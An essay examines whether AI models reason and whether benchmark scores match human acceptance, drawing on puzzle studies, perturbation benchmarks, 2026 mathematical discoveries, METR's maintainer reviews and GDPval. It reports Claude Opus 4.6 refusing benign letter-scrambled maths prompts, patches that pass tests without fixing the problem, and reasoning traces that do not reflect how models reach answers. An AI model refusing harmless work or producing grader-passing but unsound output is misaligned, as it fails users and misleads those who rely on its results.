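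Before any such training, no standard model solved more than 70% of two-person puzzles or 11% of eight-person puzzles. OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles and 67% of the 18-person puzzles. It is very unlikely to have seen the eight-person puzzles in the test, because there are about 10²⁴ different ones of this type. Its accuracy fell by 19 points between eight people and 18, a substantial decline but a gradual one given that the number of possible answers rose from 256 to 262,144.

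### Planning problems in disguise

In a planning problem, the solver must find a series of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. In the classic example, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested models on a disguised version in which the actions and the relations between blocks have unrelated names. The rules and the shortest plan are the same, so a program that works only with the problem's structure would find both versions equally hard. A model that relies on familiar descriptions of block-stacking would do worse on the disguised one.

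Planning improved considerably with reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 comparison by Valmeekam's group in which o1 did much better than earlier models. Developers have released several generations of models since then.

The more recent *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* tests two ways of renaming terms in AIME problems. One wraps words in meaningless labels, so that "number" might appear as "2(number)". The other swaps words for their opposites and states in the prompt that, for example, "most" means "least". All eight models, including a small one with 7 billion parameters, did relatively well despite these changes, whereas the 2024 models scored near zero when knights became liars. But renaming a few words in a mathematics problem is a milder disguise than renaming everything in a planning problem, so the result doesn't show how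 current models would do on Valmeekam's version.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiment on length uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver first moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If *T*(*n*) is the number of moves this takes, then

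*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work without adding any new idea.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles because their results on mathematics benchmarks were ambiguous. Reasoning models beat standard models by a wider margin on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. This could mean reasoning helps more on harder problems, or that fewer of the 2025 problems had leaked into the training data. Human contestants had done better on the 2025 exam, which suggests it was not harder. With puzzles, the team could set the difficulty directly and check every move with a simulator.

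Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four kinds of puzzle, with 25 attempts at each size. On the easiest puzzles, standard models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used less text. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to about zero, which the researchers call a collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks and began to fail at around eight.

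A solver that makes occasional mistakes will inevitably do much worse on longer puzzles, because each move is another chance to fail. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver with 99.9% accuracy per move has a 77% chance of a perfect solution with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. On a graph, this would look like a sudden loss of ability, although the solver is equally reliable at every move. The number of attempts also limits what we can conclude from a score of zero. A model with an 11% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 25 attempts about 5% of the time.

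However, Claude's moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, because a constant error rate doesn't fit its results. With ten disks, its first mistake often came at around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but it almost always succeeded. With twelve disks, it went wrong even earlier, before move 50.

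The team was surprised that the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of room to write more. It was also surprised that giving the models the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The second finding is less surprising if the models already knew the method, which is a standard textbook exercise, because a reminder doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out.

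### Replies to the collapse

The Apple paper, whose title implied that the models' reasoning was an illusion, drew a quick response. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the experiment failed to "distinguish reasoning from typing". Its three main objections concern output limits, impossible puzzles and the form of the answer.

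The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, which is too few to list every move for a large puzzle. If each move takes about ten tokens, the answer alone needs roughly 82,000 tokens at 13 disks. A model that also writes out the moves in its reasoning would exceed the limit at 12 disks. Failures at those sizes therefore don't show whether the model could solve the puzzle with a higher limit. The comment also suggests that models are somewhat aware of their limits, which might explain why they wrote less as the puzzles grew.

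The token limit explains the zero scores on the largest puzzles, but not why models began failing on smaller ones. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens at the same rate, and models were already failing at that size. Running out of tokens is also a poor explanation for a wrong move a tenth of the way through a ten-disk solution.

The objection about impossible puzzles concerns River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three actor-agent pairs and a three-person boat for more pairs. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat.

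The puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent. The first boat to bring agents to the far bank carries at most three of them. Unless all of those agents return, the boat must go back with one complete pair, which leaves at most two agents across. Later trips that take one pair over and bring one pair back make no progress, so the crossing can succeed only if a single boat takes all the remaining agents. That boat holds at most three, which makes five with the two already across. Marking a model wrong on a larger puzzle is therefore a fault in the grader, like the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

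Smaller River Crossing puzzles do have solutions, and the paper's most telling result comes from one of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and its solutions went wrong after about four. Neither the output limit nor compounding errors can explain why a model that reliably makes 31 correct moves in one puzzle can't make 11 in another. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the training data. This is the frequency explanation again, although they could not check the training data. The comment also argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty.

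The last objection is that listing every move and writing a program to produce them test different abilities. A program of a few lines can print the Tower of Hanoi moves for any number of disks. A model that writes this program understands the method, even if it would make a mistake somewhere when listing the 1,023 moves for ten disks. Which ability matters depends on the job. An accountant whose agent can run code doesn't need the model to process a thousand entries by hand. But if the model has to apply a long procedure to documents that no simple program can read, its reliability at each step matters a great deal.

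The Apple experiment is good evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures without tools, and that a model's success on one puzzle poorly predicted its success on another. We can't tell from it where a late-2026 model would start to fail, because small gains in reliability let a model complete much longer procedures. Raising the accuracy per move from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example, raises the chance of a perfect ten-disk solution from 36% to 90%.

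### Familiar problems in unfamiliar text

A problem can also be rare because of how it is presented. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* of April 2026 changes the text of the AIME problems but not the mathematics. Its 13 transformations include renaming terms, reversing the order of words or letters, interleaving two problems, and writing the text along a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle. A program can undo each one exactly, and the prompt explains how to reverse all but the simplest, which only inserts "not not" before some words.

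GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 3% and 8% on average, but the open-weight Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B 53%. The losses varied widely between layouts. Gemini solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the text ran along the rows of a grid, alternately forwards and backwards, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3's score fell from 16% to about 1%. A vertical layout breaks up the tokens that models normally read, so a change that looks trivial to a person can make a problem much harder for a model to read.

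Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, about as much as Nemotron-7B, but for a different reason. It refused to answer most of the prompts that scrambled individual letters. The researchers suspect that its safety filters mistook the encoded text for an attempt to hide forbidden instructions. A refusal still fails the user, but it is easier to notice than a wrong answer and tells us little about the model's mathematical ability.

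Some of the other losses may also make the problems look harder than they are, because the researchers stopped each attempt at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. On problems written around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per attempt and solved none, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit. A higher limit might have let it solve a few, although the researchers describe much of this output as unproductive loops.

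A second experiment in the same paper is closer to everyday use. It put several unrelated problems in one prompt, written normally rather than in zigzags. The researchers scored only the last problem and raised the limit to 128,000 tokens. All of the open-weight models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on that problem when they had to solve others first. The closed models held up better.

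To find out why accuracy dropped, the researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes. In the middle and later layers of the smaller open-weight models, 10% to 16.5% of attention went to the previous problems and their solutions. This doesn't prove that the old material caused the errors, since a model can attend to text without using it. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that presents one question at a time would miss the drop in accuracy.

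## Do these failures show that models do not reason?

Some of the researchers who measured these losses argue that if accuracy falls when a problem changes in a way that shouldn't matter, the model was matching the problem to its training data rather than reasoning about it. If models only match patterns, they should fail on any task that is really new.

### From lower scores to pattern matching

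Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as an agent, human or machine, taking logical steps towards a novel goal. The word "novel" excludes memorised solutions and imitated steps. They hypothesise that current models cannot reason in this sense and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". The replicated steps can be quite abstract, so the hypothesis doesn't require models to copy whole answers. As evidence, they offer their own results and a study that linked a model's accuracy to how often the material appeared in its training data.

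Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". It is approximate because a model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word and may blend several sources, whereas a database returns an exact record. His main evidence is that GPT-4 solved about 30% of block-stacking problems but did far worse on the disguised versions. He compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which once showed how a candidate thinks but now mostly shows who has studied interview questions.

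Both arguments work backwards from a loss to its cause, so their strength depends on how likely the same loss would be under other causes:

odds after = odds before × P(loss | pattern matching) / P(loss | other cause).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pattern matcher has a 95% chance of losing points on altered problems, and that a solver that understands the problems but makes slips has an 80% chance. Seeing the loss then multiplies the odds of pattern matching by only 1.2, which raises its probability from 50% to 54%. A good control, such as giving the model a calculator, can provide much stronger evidence. If the loss would persist 90% of the time under pattern matching and 10% of the time under slips, seeing it persist multiplies the odds of pattern matching by nine.

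### Rival explanations and their controls

Each of these explanations makes a prediction that a suitable control can test:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled solution | The model gives the original problem's answer, and does better on new problems that resemble no famous one | New problems of equal difficulty |
| Harder problem | People lose accuracy too | People solve both versions |
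| Arithmetic slips | The steps are right but the sums are wrong, especially with large numbers | A calculator or code |
| Sensible reading of an unclear question | Losses cluster on questions whose wording careful readers dispute | An audit of the wording |
| Awkward tokens | Losses depend on spelling, spacing or layout | The same problem in several notations |
| Output limit | Answers break off, mostly on long problems | A higher limit, or a program as the answer |
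| Refusal | The model gives no answer | A separate count of refusals |

Several of the performance drops in earlier experiments shrink under these controls. Letting Phi-2 write code removed nearly all of its drop on altered arithmetic, and an audit of the wording removed GPT-4o's drop on problems with irrelevant clauses. But the controls don't explain the drop on the puzzle about two cars that drive apart and never meet. This altered version is easier than the original and needs no arithmetic, and most of the drop remained after an instruction to read the text literally, so recall of the original puzzle is the best explanation.

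The cause can also differ between models. Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompt formats on the eight models whose scores had dropped most clearly on GSM-Symbolic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the worked examples listed every quantity before the solution, which suggests that it had trouble tracking which number belonged to which object. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer at all in the new formats, perhaps because it could not follow the format and solve the problem at the same time. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models whose drops Długosz and colleagues could not explain by anything other than learned patterns.

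Długosz and colleagues present these diagnoses as hypotheses, which researchers would have to test by looking inside the models. Apart from Phi-2's, none of the eight drops was significant after correction for multiple tests, so some of the differences between formats may be noise.

The controls aren't perfect either. A calculator should remove arithmetic slips, but Długosz and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers can also disturb a model's choice of steps. The way models split numbers into tokens may contribute to this. Some models split 12345 into 123 and 45, but split 12,345 into 12, a comma and 345. If accuracy still drops when a model has a calculator, researchers therefore need to test other notations before concluding that pattern matching is the likely cause.

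### Reading the written steps

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, warn against relying on a model's working to tell these causes apart. Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't guarantee that the text before the answer is correct or that the answer follows from it. So even when the working shows a correct plan and one wrong sum, the cause may not be arithmetic.

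*Beyond Semantics* (2025) uses mazes to examine the question. The researchers trained models on the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, so that a program could check whether each step they wrote was valid. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes two results from Kambhampati's laboratory. Replacing correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task, and a model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones but still reached the right solution.

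Other groups have also found that a model's written reasoning may not determine its answer. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, models could use strings of dots in place of a readable chain of reasoning. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

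So neat working is only weak evidence that the model used those steps to reach its answer, and a model that writes muddled working may still be able to solve the problem. A better way to test whether the model used a step is to change or delete it and see whether the answer changes. Outsiders can't easily do this with the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw text of their models' working. The researchers Quanta interviewed acknowledged that results from smaller open models may not apply to the newest products.

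This problem doesn't arise when the steps are themselves the product. Whether a mathematical proof is valid or a program runs correctly doesn't depend on how it was produced.

### How people do on similar questions

If people who can reason also make these mistakes, the mistakes can't prove that a model doesn't reason. The main perturbation experiments compared models with an answer key rather than with people, so the best human evidence comes from older studies with different questions.

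People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, they may accept "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow, as replacing roses with cows shows. *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Song and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lampinen and colleagues as evidence that language models show similar biases.

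Misleading questions catch people too. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. This resembles a model's answer to a familiar riddle with one detail changed. Children also do sums that can't answer the question. Around 1980, a mathematics-teaching institute in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked for the captain's age. Seventy-six of them calculated an answer from the numbers.

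But models also make mistakes that people mostly avoid. Song and colleagues report that earlier information interferes with memory of later updates much more in models than in people. They also describe models as poor at suppressing a learned response when the situation changes, which is consistent with the failures on altered puzzles. Hardly any adult who can solve a school arithmetic problem would fail it because a child's name in it was changed.

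*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) directly compared people and models on a different task, working out a logical rule from examples, and found a closer match between them. Some models were as accurate as people and, like people, did worse on some rules than others. A model also reproduced human learning better than the best existing theories based on explicit logical symbols.

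Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the field lacks adequate methods for such comparisons. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she proposes adapting methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain their answers either. Simply giving people the same original and altered questions, without warning them, would improve the perturbation experiments.

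### How a model adds 36 and 59

Research on the internal workings of models suggests that the dispute is too simple in assuming that a model either retrieves an answer or reasons its way to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

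The same features for 6 and 9 also helped in other contexts, such as working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number, so the model wasn't recalling a stored sum. It wasn't using the school method either. A procedure like this can generalise to new sums and still fail in ways a person wouldn't expect. The example is also another reason to distrust a model's account of its own method.

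*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model trained only to predict the next token can end up anywhere between pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning, depending on the structure of its training data. Such a model can follow exact steps on a well-structured task and fall back on statistical patterns when the next step is unclear. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh et al., 2026) likewise describes model reasoning as a family of behaviours that depend on the task, the tools and the training. If this is right, a failure on one kind of problem is weak evidence about whether the model reasons on another.

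### New mathematics in 2026

The strongest evidence against a general inability to reason comes from problems that nobody had solved. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly 1 apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum is *n*^(1 + *o*(1)), where *o*(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least

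*n*^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The proof starts from the grid, whose points correspond to numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. If *u* is a number of length 1, then any point *x* and the point *x* + *u* are one unit apart. An arrangement therefore has many unit distances if many such *u* connect its points. The model replaced the numbers *a* + *bi* with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, which supply enough values of *u* to produce more unit distances than the grid does.

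Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They trace its main tools to earlier work in number theory but identify the use of ever more complicated number systems as new. Thomas Bloom explains that people had missed it because someone had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, persist with generalising the grid, and know the relevant number theory.

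Timothy Gowers, another of the mathematicians, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. With *k* bits of hints, the difficulty is roughly

2*ᵏ* + *t*,

where *t* is the time needed to rebuild the proof from the hints, because an expert without them could try all 2*ᵏ* possibilities. Ten bits mean about a thousand possibilities, and 40 bits mean about a trillion. Patience can therefore replace a short series of hints but not a long one. Gowers guesses that this proof needed fairly few, starting with "look for a counterexample". But he also expects AI to solve problems soon that are harder to explain away like this.

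Recall of a known solution can't explain the result, because no solution existed. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second system, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and working without internet access, arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's proof after 15 rounds of exploration. Researchers were already testing Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, before OpenAI's announcement, so the model is unlikely to have learned the proof in training. However, the team that ran the system chose the problem after learning that another model had solved it.

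In July a model helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which said that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. The determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²). According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard University used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, which is a map in three dimensions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

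Kambhampati warned in 2024 that a person who knows the answer can steer a model towards it by prompting again after each wrong guess. He called this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's cues. The effect can't explain the unit distance proof, which Alon and colleagues say the model generated in one attempt before people helped improve the write-up. Alpöge may have guided Claude more, but he couldn't have steered it towards a counterexample that nobody knew.

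### What the discoveries leave open

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that occasional success at reasoning tasks often reflects overfitting to common patterns. That is a fair objection to a high score on familiar questions, but a model can't overfit to a proof that doesn't exist yet. Under Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition, reasoning requires logical steps towards a novel goal, so the unit distance proof qualifies. Their claim may still hold for the small 2024 models they mostly relied on, but it is false of language models in general.

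The results are also too numerous to be a fluke. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories criticise AI companies, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate when they accepted that models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

Kambhampati told Quanta in 2026 that models are somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model could build a new proof by joining pieces of reasoning it has learned. The discoveries don't refute this view, and the unit distance proof did combine known tools. But if retrieval can produce new proofs of this quality, users can't assume that a model will fail on new problems just because it relies on retrieval.

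Nor do the discoveries tell a user how often a model will succeed. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 500, the chance of at least one correct proof is 99.3%, and a reliable checker would find that proof among the failures. Someone who asks the model once and can't check the answer has only a 1% chance of getting a correct proof. OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems but didn't report in its announcement how many the model failed to solve.

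In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who uses models every day, finds them useful for code, references and proofs but says they need considerable supervision. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find mistakes in it and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat agreement among the models as proof that the argument is correct, because different models can make the same errors.

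Researchers also disagree about how much more reliable models have become on long, exact procedures. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the failures Apple found on puzzles came from a quirk of training, and that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have this quirk. He has a stake in the answer, and Quanta's essay gives no new measurements. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, said that users need a system to apply a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

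Kambhampati attributes much of the recent progress to training on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as writing code that runs or a proof that a program accepts. If he is right, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to performance on tasks without such checks, such as advising a client or judging whether a contract is fair.

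## Would work that passes the test be accepted by the people who asked for it?

The automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified let anyone score a new model on 500 programming tasks without asking an engineer to read any code. But the tests check only what the code does. The people who asked for the code may also want it to be readable, documented and consistent with the project's conventions. A2 − A3 is the loss in success when these people, rather than an automatic grader, judge the work.

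METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an example in its *Research Update* (2025). The task is to write a function that extracts part of a text without breaking an emoji into meaningless pieces. The project's 26 tests check what the function returns for different inputs, such as empty text or negative positions. An agent could pass them all without writing any documentation or tests of its own, though the project expects both.

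Graders also make the opposite mistake and reject work that people would accept. Across a whole benchmark,

A2 − A3 = P(passes the grader, but people reject it) − P(fails the grader, but people accept it).

Faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified raise the last term. METR still expected the loss to be positive, because developers now use automatic graders to train models as well as test them, and that training rewards the qualities a grader can check.

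### What the maintainers accepted

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR measured how much of the work that passes the benchmark would be rejected. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means adopting it. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project adopts. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

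The maintainers reviewed patches (sets of code changes) by five models from 2024 and 2025, mixed with patches by people. METR didn't tell them who had written each one. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, as they would in their normal work, except that METR told them to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the models to write any.

They reviewed 296 AI patches. METR's appendix lists 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 appear to be failed patches that METR used for a separate check. Press reports such as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* give only the total, which can suggest that all 296 had passed.

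METR counted all other patches that failed the tests as rejected. On that basis, the models' automatic grader scores averaged 34.9 points higher than their acceptance rates.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Some of that gap has nothing to do with AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68%. They were working on old versions of the code without the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have disagreed with earlier reviewers about style. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being ready.

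METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% becomes 50%. The automatic grader's scores don't change, because all the human patches pass the tests. After this adjustment, the average gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

The adjustment divides the average acceptance rate by 0.68, which narrows the gap between the test score and the acceptance rate from 34.9 points to 24.2. For that division to add 10.7 points, the average acceptance rate must have been about 23% before the adjustment, and adding the 34.9-point gap gives an average test score of about 58%. So the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

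The unadjusted gap of 35 points is more relevant to a project that wants to know how many AI patches it could adopt unchanged. The 24-point gap is more useful for comparing AI with human contributors, but the comparison isn't fair because the agents had one attempt, whereas the human patches were final versions and human developers can usually revise their work after feedback.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. Replacing the 68% baseline with 55% or 81% gives a gap of 16 or 30 points, respectively. The gap is real, but its size is less certain than the published standard error indicates.

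METR's treatment of failed patches could also inflate the gap, if the maintainers would have accepted some of them. To check, METR had the maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and they found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI found faulty tests in at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks. METR's sample is too small to show whether the two results conflict, because one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

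### Why the patches failed review

Maintainers rejected some patches only because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Other patches passed every test but broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem. A user could tolerate verbose or nonstandard code in a throwaway script, but not the other faults.

The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 then had fewer outright failures and more patches whose only fault was poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

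These differences could matter to someone choosing a model. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
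| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by test results but joint last by the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length and the 50% point often lies outside the data. Still, GPT-5's drop in rank is consistent with the maintainers' complaints about its code.

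The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The adjusted gap grew by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, so the growth isn't significant at the 5% level. Among models that were the best available at their release, it grew by 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn it seemed to shrink. The gap also varied from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, but a single person reviewed all the pytest patches, so that difference may come from one strict reviewer.

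METR thinks that better prompts and feedback could fix many of the faults, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, wrote on X that gaps of this size close quickly at the current rate of progress. The study also used published tasks, some of which the models had probably seen in training. It therefore measures how changing the grader affects results on familiar work, and the effect on unfamiliar work could be larger or smaller.

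### Bigger changes, and no acceptable patches

METR's earlier study, from August 2025, used larger tasks, for which the human patches changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the maintainers of two open-source projects an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

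Only 4 of those 15 patches had passed the tests. If reviewers accept 40% of passing patches, as in the later study, they would reject all of a random four about 13% of the time. The lack of accepted patches therefore doesn't show that the larger tasks had a lower acceptance rate. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and there was no human baseline to show how strict they were.

All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't properly complete the task. Each fault might be easy to fix, but a patch needs to avoid all of them to be accepted.

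METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent's work was therefore still useful, though reviewing it also takes time. METR suggests that the gap between passing the tests and being ready may partly explain why AI tools slowed experienced developers in its trial earlier that year.

### Experts choose between two pieces of work

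Most jobs don't come with software tests, so some newer benchmarks rely on human judgement from the start. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical-equipment maker has to prepare a price quote for a client. The 220 tasks that OpenAI published take a professional almost seven hours on average.

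To score a model, experts in the occupation read the request and any reference files, then compare the model's work with a professional's, both unlabeled. The graders could sometimes guess the source, since OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison takes over an hour. For the main results, OpenAI collected three attempts from each model at each task and had three experts grade each attempt. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie.

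When GDPval launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI left GDPval out of its announcement of GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), so the April scores don't cover the newest generation.

A score of 84.9% doesn't mean that clients would accept 84.9% of the work. An expert can prefer the professional's version and still find the model's usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated the model's work "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% they thought the model's work was better than the professional's. If the same proportions held for GPT-5.5, which lost 15.1% of its comparisons, about 4% of its work would be worse than the professional's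 and unfit for use. That is a rough guess, since a stronger model may fail in different ways. No one checked whether the work that won was good enough to use.

Two experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. An AI grader agreed with the experts nearly as often, 66% of the time, but it could still be biased in favour of some models.

Patwardhan and colleagues also work out when it pays to try a model first. Suppose an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. If *H* is the time to do the task, *R* the time to review the model's attempt, *T* the model's own running time and *w* the chance that the work is good enough, the expected time is

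*T* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

This is less than *H* only if *w* is greater than (*T* + *R*)/*H*. On the 220 published tasks, *R* averages 109 minutes and *H* averages 404, so the model has to succeed at least 27% of the time, or slightly more if its running time is included. With GPT-5's success rate of 39%, the expert would finish 1.12 times as fast. With a success rate of 84.9%, the expert would finish about 2.4 times as fast, not counting the model's running time. The calculation leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

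GDPval tasks are also more fully specified than most work. The prompt supplies the full context, and the model can't ask questions. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find the data. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that about 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

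GDPval has no test score for the same work, so it can't supply a value for A2 − A3. Its results do show that high scores are possible with human judges, at least for well-specified office work.

### Would a client pay for it?

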